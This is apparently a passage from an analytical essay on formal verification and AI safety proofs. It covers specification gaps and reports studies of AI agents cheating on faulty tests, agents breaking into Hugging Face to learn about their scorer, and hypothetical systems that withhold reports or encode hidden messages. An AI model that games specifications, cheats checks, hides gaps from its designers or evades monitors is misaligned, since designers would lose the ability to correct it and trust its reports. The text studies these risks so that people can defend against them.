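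Here, reading the proof can make the system safer. The proof assumes that the distance reading never falls faster than 2 metres a second, which suggests that the designers imagined people walking into view, not stepping out from behind a stack of pallets. An uncertain robot could infer that pallets near a walkway are outside the situation the designers planned for and be careful around them, whereas another system might use the same assumption only to find where the guarantee ends.

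*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, however, that the system must know which rewards the designers could have chosen from and how an agent would behave under each. The designers' true intention must also be among the possibilities it considers. A robot that considers only whether its designers meant detected people or nearby people would still send parcels sliding past people's legs if it never considered that parcels can hurt them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even unlimited data from most sources wouldn't identify a unique reward function. A system that tries to satisfy every conceivable intention may end up doing nothing, because almost any action is bad according to at least one of them.

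Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach reduced side effects and reward hacking in tests. But as with learning from patches, no safety proof would show that the system follows the intention it infers.

### Making it worthwhile to report a gap

Giving the system somewhere to report problems is easier. Without that, a model may make something up. One test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) checks whether a model invents an answer when an item is missing from a data-entry job. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

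| What the agents had | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Each row covers 360 runs. With both measures in place, six of the eight models never cheated, and they solved about as many problems as before (52.5% overall, compared with 50.6%). The agents almost never filed a report and cheated in the same run. Their reports also revealed faults in 10.1% of runs where monitoring had missed them, and 99.4% of the reports identified a real fault, compared with 85.8% of the monitor's warnings.

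Two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cheating, and one of them cheated more with the tool alone or the policy alone than with neither. Gomez cautions that nine problems are too few to be sure the result generalises, especially since the initial cheating rate varied from 2.5% to 77.5% between problems. Still, the result fits what Zhong and colleagues found when they let models flag a task for a person.

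Reporting helped these agents because they were stuck on faulty tests. The warehouse robot isn't stuck, and it would lose 35 parcels an hour by reporting the pallets. If it is a maximiser and expects to work for 1,000 hours, it would want a reward worth about 35,000 parcels before it gave up the trick. With a reward that large, a system that helps to write specifications could plant gaps and report them later, and any system might send the designers too many trivial reports. Rewarding good reports during training may work better than rewarding each one once the system is in use. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed training its agents with graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

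Rewarding a system for reporting gaps is more valuable when the system is a capable reader, because it can find more of them. But it can also choose which ones to report. A robot might collect the reward for reporting the gap involving sliding parcels, which is worth 80 an hour to it, and keep quiet about the one involving pallets, which is worth 95.

### Withholding the proof

If reading its safety proof helps a system find gaps, designers could withhold the proof. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends keeping evaluation material secure so that developers can't game it, and the same reasoning applies to the systems themselves. The paper also suggests dividing a goal-directed system into parts that have narrow tasks and no direct knowledge of one another, though it notes that researchers had done few experiments on such designs. In the warehouse, the planner might propose movements without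 seeing the rule, while a separate checker approves or blocks them.

Withholding documents from a system helps most when the system gets few attempts, and it protects the wording of a rule better than its numbers. Suppose the planner knows there is a speed limit somewhere between 0 and 2.25 metres a second. If it proposes the middle of the remaining range each time, it can find the limit to within 0.01 after eight answers from the checker. It would take longer to work out that the rule depends on whether people are detected rather than whether they are present, because the planner would first have to think of that possibility.

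Secrecy can give a system a reason to break in, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But their uncertainty about the scorer kept them from using an easy cheat.

The main drawback of hiding the specification from AI systems is the loss of outside scrutiny. Dalrymple and colleagues see it as a major advantage of formal specifications that regulators and the public can read them and challenge their assumptions. Rival companies or countries can also use them to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. An outsider might notice that the warehouse rule doesn't cover sliding parcels. But designers can hardly publish a specification without exposing it to AI systems, since those systems search the web and later ones may train on whatever is there.

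Designers could instead publish the specification and the assumptions but hold back the rest of the proof. Cryptographers have developed *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. Such a proof could let outsiders confirm that a valid safety proof exists while its invariants and safety margins stay private. Keeping the margins private would make it harder for the robot to use them up, but would do little to hide the specification gap, which a careful reader can find from the rule alone.

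Another compromise is to publish the whole specification but keep some extra checks secret, changing them often enough that a system can't learn them by trial and error. Zhong and colleagues' results support having both, because hiding the tests prevented nearly all successful cheating on the repair jobs but also made the models worse at honest work.

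## Is a safety proof worth having against a system that can read it?

A correct proof keeps its value when a system reads it, because reading a theorem doesn't make it false, whereas a secret check loses much of its value once a system works out what it is. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rest their case for proofs on this point in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. For example, if a login routine provably admits nobody without valid credentials, a system far cleverer than the routine's designers can study the proof for a year and will still need credentials, unless one of the proof's assumptions is wrong.

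Testing offers no such protection, because a capable adversary needs only one input the testers skipped. Defenders can use AI to find and fix bugs, but attackers can use the same tools. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks verified software could free defenders from having to find bugs before attackers do. Gopinathan's experiment with a verified compression program gives this some support, since his agent found bugs only in places the proofs didn't cover.

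Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful system may find.

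This is correct in principle for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. One could list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or amount to a proof that there is none. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof may exist but be too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. And if the axioms describe the machine only partly, the violation may occur only in some other machine that fits the same description. The argument is a good reason to distrust unproved systems when the adversary is strong, but it doesn't show that each of them has a flaw.

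A safety proof covers only violations of the written property. Tegmark and Omohundro mention, as an example of poor security, that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was "00000000". A lock proven to open only for the right code would have met its specification even with a code that easy to guess.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes having a powerful neural network write ordinary code with a proof, then deploying the code instead of the network. He reports that AI systems given a formal specification produced verified programs 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The deployed code doesn't plan or read anything about itself. But the network that writes it does read the specification and chooses among the programs that satisfy it, as Tan's model did when it returned 0 for the packing task. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal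 Verification is Overrated*, expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it, in a loop, what to do next.

### Taking a system over, or choosing within its rules

Some supporters of formal verification argue that even a very loose specification gives strong protection against takeover. They have in mind *code injection*, in which an attacker gets a system to run the attacker's own program. The classic method is to send more input than the system has reserved space for, so that the excess overwrites memory holding instructions. Attackers keep inventing new variants, so a specification could never name them all, but these supporters argue that it can protect the system without doing so.

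Take an internet service that adds positive numbers on request, and suppose its specification requires only that every output be positive:

∀ *x*: out(*x*) > 0.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose some input lets an attacker run any program at all on the service.
2. The attacker could then run a program that outputs 0.
3. That would violate the specification.
4. The proof shows that no input leads to a violation, so no such input exists.

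The specification doesn't mention memory or injection, but the argument works as long as the specification forbids at least one thing the attacker could program. A stricter specification that required the output to equal the correct sum would work no better.

The argument works for a service that is verified from end to end, provided the proof covers the code as it actually runs, including its use of memory, and the attacker can control the output. Suppose an unverified program does the sums and a small verified gate replaces any result below 1 with 1. Every output is provably positive, but an attacker could still take over everything behind the gate and choose any positive output. An attacker might also copy private data without changing the output.

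This limits how far the argument applies to large models, since the available proofs are about the gate. If planted instructions hijack an agent behind Sankar and colleagues' tool-call checker, the checker's theorem still holds, but the attacker can make the agent do anything the policy allows.

The argument offers even less protection against a reasoner's own choices. It works against injected code because an attacker who can do anything can also violate the specification, which would contradict the proof. A reasoner that stays within its specification creates no such contradiction. If the specification requires only a positive number, the reasoner can answer 2 + 3 with 7, 1, or a number that encodes a message to another system. That loose specification was good enough against injected code, but it allows the reasoner to give any of these answers.

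Suppose a shopping agent provably never spends more than the customer's credit limit. Then no attacker has complete control of its orders, because an attacker who did could exceed the limit. But the agent itself can still buy 400 umbrellas the customer doesn't want, if the total is within the limit.

The argument does help with a reasoner in one respect. A reasoner is an insider only to its own rules, so it has to attack other people's computers from outside. The OpenAI agents that sought information about their scorer had to break into Hugging Face to get it. A reasoner's intelligence won't help it get around its specification by attacking other machines if those machines are provably free of the flaws it needs. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, describes the goal as an infrastructure that powerful AI can't subvert. Hatfield-Dodds replied to the post that better software security would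 be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. That seems too narrow after July 2026, although secure servers don't prevent harm a system causes with permissions it already has.

### When the adversary looks for errors in the model

Logins and sums are software, but most of the harm people worry about happens outside computers, and critics doubt that proofs can cover it. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each one and the next. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why.

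Another critic, whom Ammann quotes, gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers verified that certain internal bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof about the landing itself. The critic says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

Suppose a world model is wrong in one situation out of a million. Chance will rarely produce that situation, and engineers can add a margin in case it does. But a system working to make the proof fail can look for the situation and bring it about. If it has read the proof, it can start its search from the listed assumptions.

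*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a real example in computer memory. A circuit diagram may imply that a certain program can't change memory cell 2, but a proof based on that diagram assumes ideal transistors. In the *rowhammer* attack, the program rapidly changes cells 1 and 3, and the resulting electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2 between them.

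The page, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no to the question in its title. It says a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and it doesn't call for waiting for one. It compares AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seat belts. On this view, proofs are irrelevant because they would remove a small remaining risk, while the actual risk is enormous. The rowhammer example counts against treating a proof as conclusive, but it is hardly a reason to go without one, because rowhammer works on unverified programs too.

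Ammann's main reply is that a world model has to be accurate but needn't be exact. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. This helps against an adversary too, because if the proof covers every temperature below 50, a system that can choose the temperature gains nothing by picking the worst one. The adversary has to find something the model excludes altogether, as happened with rowhammer.

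Martinez Suñe, answering the critic who wrote about Mars, points out that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require a 0% failure rate, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That is fair, and such a limit works well for harm that happens by chance, but it is less reassuring when a system picks its own situations. A 1% chance of harm on average could be a 100% chance in the one situation out of a hundred that the system prefers, so the limit has to hold separately for everything the system might choose to do.

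Ammann also limits the proposal to AI systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. But rowhammer exploited a known kind of physical effect that the model left out, and a system well below Ammann's upper limit might find another.

The argument about DNA synthesis shows how much the wording of a safety claim matters. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that design systems would produce only things provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this was like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann replied with a cautious test for viruses. For each pair of a protein the virus encodes and a protein on the surface of human cells,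 the test would model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius and check whether the pair could let the virus in.

Omohundro answered differently, writing that they had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. That theorem looks achievable, at least for the software, but it is much weaker because it doesn't cover human safety, which is left to the board. The specification gap now consists of the board's mistakes and any harmful product that somebody could assemble from allowed pieces. A capable reader of the list could search for both.

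Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether their approach is feasible, and about powerful AI in general when asked why it matters. The DNA example partly supports his complaint, but a machine that makes only what is on a list would still be a real improvement on one that makes whatever a customer orders.

### Do impossibility theorems settle the matter?

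Some critics claim that verification must fail for a mathematical reason. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) describes an agent as a program that takes the history of its perceptions and actions and returns the next action. He defines a rule as a set of good histories, chosen so that the agent always has a good action available. He shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it always follows the rule.

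His result follows from Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For any program *Q*, we can write a new program that runs *Q* and then does something unsafe. If *Q* does nothing unsafe, the new program is unsafe exactly when *Q* eventually stops. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every program could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

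*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, answers a similar argument about superintelligence. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can write programs with verification in mind and design an AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

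The reply is correct, and formal verification has always worked this way. A verifier may reject any program whose safety it can't determine. It will then reject some safe programs, but it never has to accept an unsafe one.

Jilk grants most of this. He accepts that people can prove things about particular agents by hand, though they would have to redo the proof after every change to the code. He also suggests a "deontological governor", which approves or blocks each proposed action, much as Sankar and colleagues' checker does. The governor needs no new proof when the agent learns something.

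He raises a harder problem about successors. If a rule forbids an agent from building another agent that would break the rule, the governor has to determine whether a proposed successor will ever break it, which is undecidable in general. Designers could require every successor to have the same governor, but this restricts which kinds of successor the agent can build, and it isn't clear that a program can always check whether the governor is installed properly.

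Jilk's best argument against relying on proofs doesn't depend on a theorem, and it would hold even if the verifier were perfect. Suppose a system must never kill a human, and its designers define killing with a list of weapons, poisons and other methods. As with the banned drugs in Arbital's story, an agent that gains reward from a killing will find a method that isn't on the list. If the designers instead forbid it to cause a death, they have to define "cause", which raises problems about responsibility and risk.

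### A newer theorem about bounded verification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a much stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can certify a genuinely general AI system as persistently safe. Of the paper's several theorems, the one closest to the case of a system that has read about its own check concerns what he calls bounded verification schemes.

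In such a scheme, the verdict depends only on how the system behaves on a finite set of inputs, called the observation window. The scheme is *faithful* if it approves any system that behaves correctly throughout the window. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for every faithful scheme, there is a changing system that violates the safety property at every stage and is approved at every stage. The proof uses a system that behaves correctly on inputs in the window and incorrectly on all others. Such other inputs always exist because the window is finite and the set of possible inputs is infinite.

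The construction is quite a good model of a system that knows the test plan, because it uses the window explicitly. But it depends on that knowledge. If the examiners draw inputs at random after the system is fixed, a system that misbehaves on only 1% of inputs has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of passing 500 tests. The system in the proof misbehaves on nearly all inputs, so it would fail at once.

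The theorem doesn't support the conclusion about proofs, because a proof checker is not a scheme of this kind. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes can examine only a limited part of the system's behaviour, because it can't check infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can read the code instead of running it, as Dafny did when it verified the search routine for lists of every length.

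A proof checker isn't faithful in his sense either, because it rejects a program that comes without a proof, however well the program has behaved so far. He dismisses unfaithful schemes, arguing that they either approve nothing or reject some safe system. But he shows only that the rejected system behaves correctly inside the window, and it may be dangerous outside. Even if the system is safe, rejecting it wastes it but gives nobody false assurance.

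Another of his theorems states that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every self-rewriting program whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety status. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, but this doesn't follow, as a small example shows.

Let a program count as safe if it answers every input with a positive number. Let every program rewrite itself by the same rule, which depends on its current answer to the input 0:

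- If that answer is odd, the program adds 2 to all its answers.
- If that answer is even, the program answers 0 to everything from then on.
- If it gives no answer, the new program never answers anything.

This rule meets the theorem's conditions, including that it makes some safe programs unsafe, such as the one that always answers 2. The rule turns the program that always answers 1 into one that answers 3, then 5, then 7, and after *k* rewrites the program answers 2*k* + 1. It never stops changing, yet one can prove by induction that it is safe forever. Such a proof is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out an algorithm that judges every program correctly.

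Later in the paper, Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a system could attach a proof to each action. The check would be fast, but the system couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a sensible description of the trade-off, and much milder than the paper's conclusion. The remaining obstacle for large neural networks is that nobody currently knows how to build one in a form people can verify, though no theorem shows that it's impossible.

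### How tightly can people state what they want?

The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of the methods used. They disagree about how much of the safety people want can be written as a formula without allowing unintended behavior that a capable system would choose.

One critic gives the example of an old database server on the internet. People can prove that their own program behaves as they specified. But to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in that server, they would need a model of the server and of everything else the program might affect. A rule about a program's own workings is much easier to state precisely than a rule about its effects on others.

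Four properties that people often want from AI systems show the range. The last column is a rough judgement, not a measurement.

| Property | A formal version | What it still permits | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every read and write stays inside memory that the program may use | Mixing up data within a permitted block | Very small |
| Access control | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | Using credentials that somebody gave away | Moderate |
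| Physical separation | A fast arm never comes within 2 metres of a person | Harm from sliding parcels or other machines | Moderate to large |
| "Do not manipulate people" | None, only stand-ins such as a ban on false statements | Misleading people with true statements | Very large |

Memory safety has an exact definition. If a program may use the *n* addresses starting at *a*, every address *p* that it reads or writes there must satisfy *a* ≤ *p* < *a* + *n*. This leaves a small gap between specification and intent. For example, a program that keeps all its users' records in one large array could show one user another's data without reading outside the array. There are few other ways to satisfy the rule and defeat its purpose, because the purpose is modest and doesn't include, for instance, stopping a program from deleting all its owner's files.

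Tegmark and Omohundro call the formal statement for access control quite easy to write, but they also expect advanced AI to influence people by persuasion, bribery and blackmail. If someone tells a system the password, it has valid credentials, and granting it access is consistent with the theorem. A system with its own account doesn't need to ask anyone for a password. Designers can narrow this gap between specification and intent by tying each permission to a particular task, but they then have to define the tasks.

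The table's physical separation rule covers all people, not only *detected* people, so hiding them behind pallets no longer satisfies it. But the proof has to assume that the sensors find everyone. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors and tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They note that an attacker might alter a single camera's video, so several sensors should check one another. They also cite an attack on a chip in which a hidden capacitor slowly charges whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door.

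Nobody has a formal version of "do not manipulate people". In the discussion below Ammann's post, a sceptic asked how one would write it. One commenter read the proposal as saying that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits *N*, so the system should send fewer than *N*, but nobody knows what *N* is. The same commenter thought that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute would be more dangerous than 1,000 over a year, so a single number wouldn't be enough. A strict limit would also rule out most useful explanations, while a ban on false statements would permit a true statement or a genuine photograph presented out of context.

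Exploiting some gaps also helps a system more than exploiting others. A system rarely does its job better by confusing records inside an array. But a system whose score depends on people's approval or agreement can often raise it by influencing them in ways no rule covers. So the property with the largest gap is also the one where a capable system gains most by looking for what the specification missed. A system that reads a proof of memory safety learns mainly to look elsewhere, but one that reads a list of forbidden kinds of persuasion learns which kinds the list omits.

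A precise rule can limit the damage from a vague one. Suppose a company can't define manipulation, but can prove that its customer-service agent never pays out more than £500 a day in refunds, and that no employee can raise the limit during a conversation. The agent may still talk a supervisor into approving undeserved refunds, but they can't total more than £500 a day.
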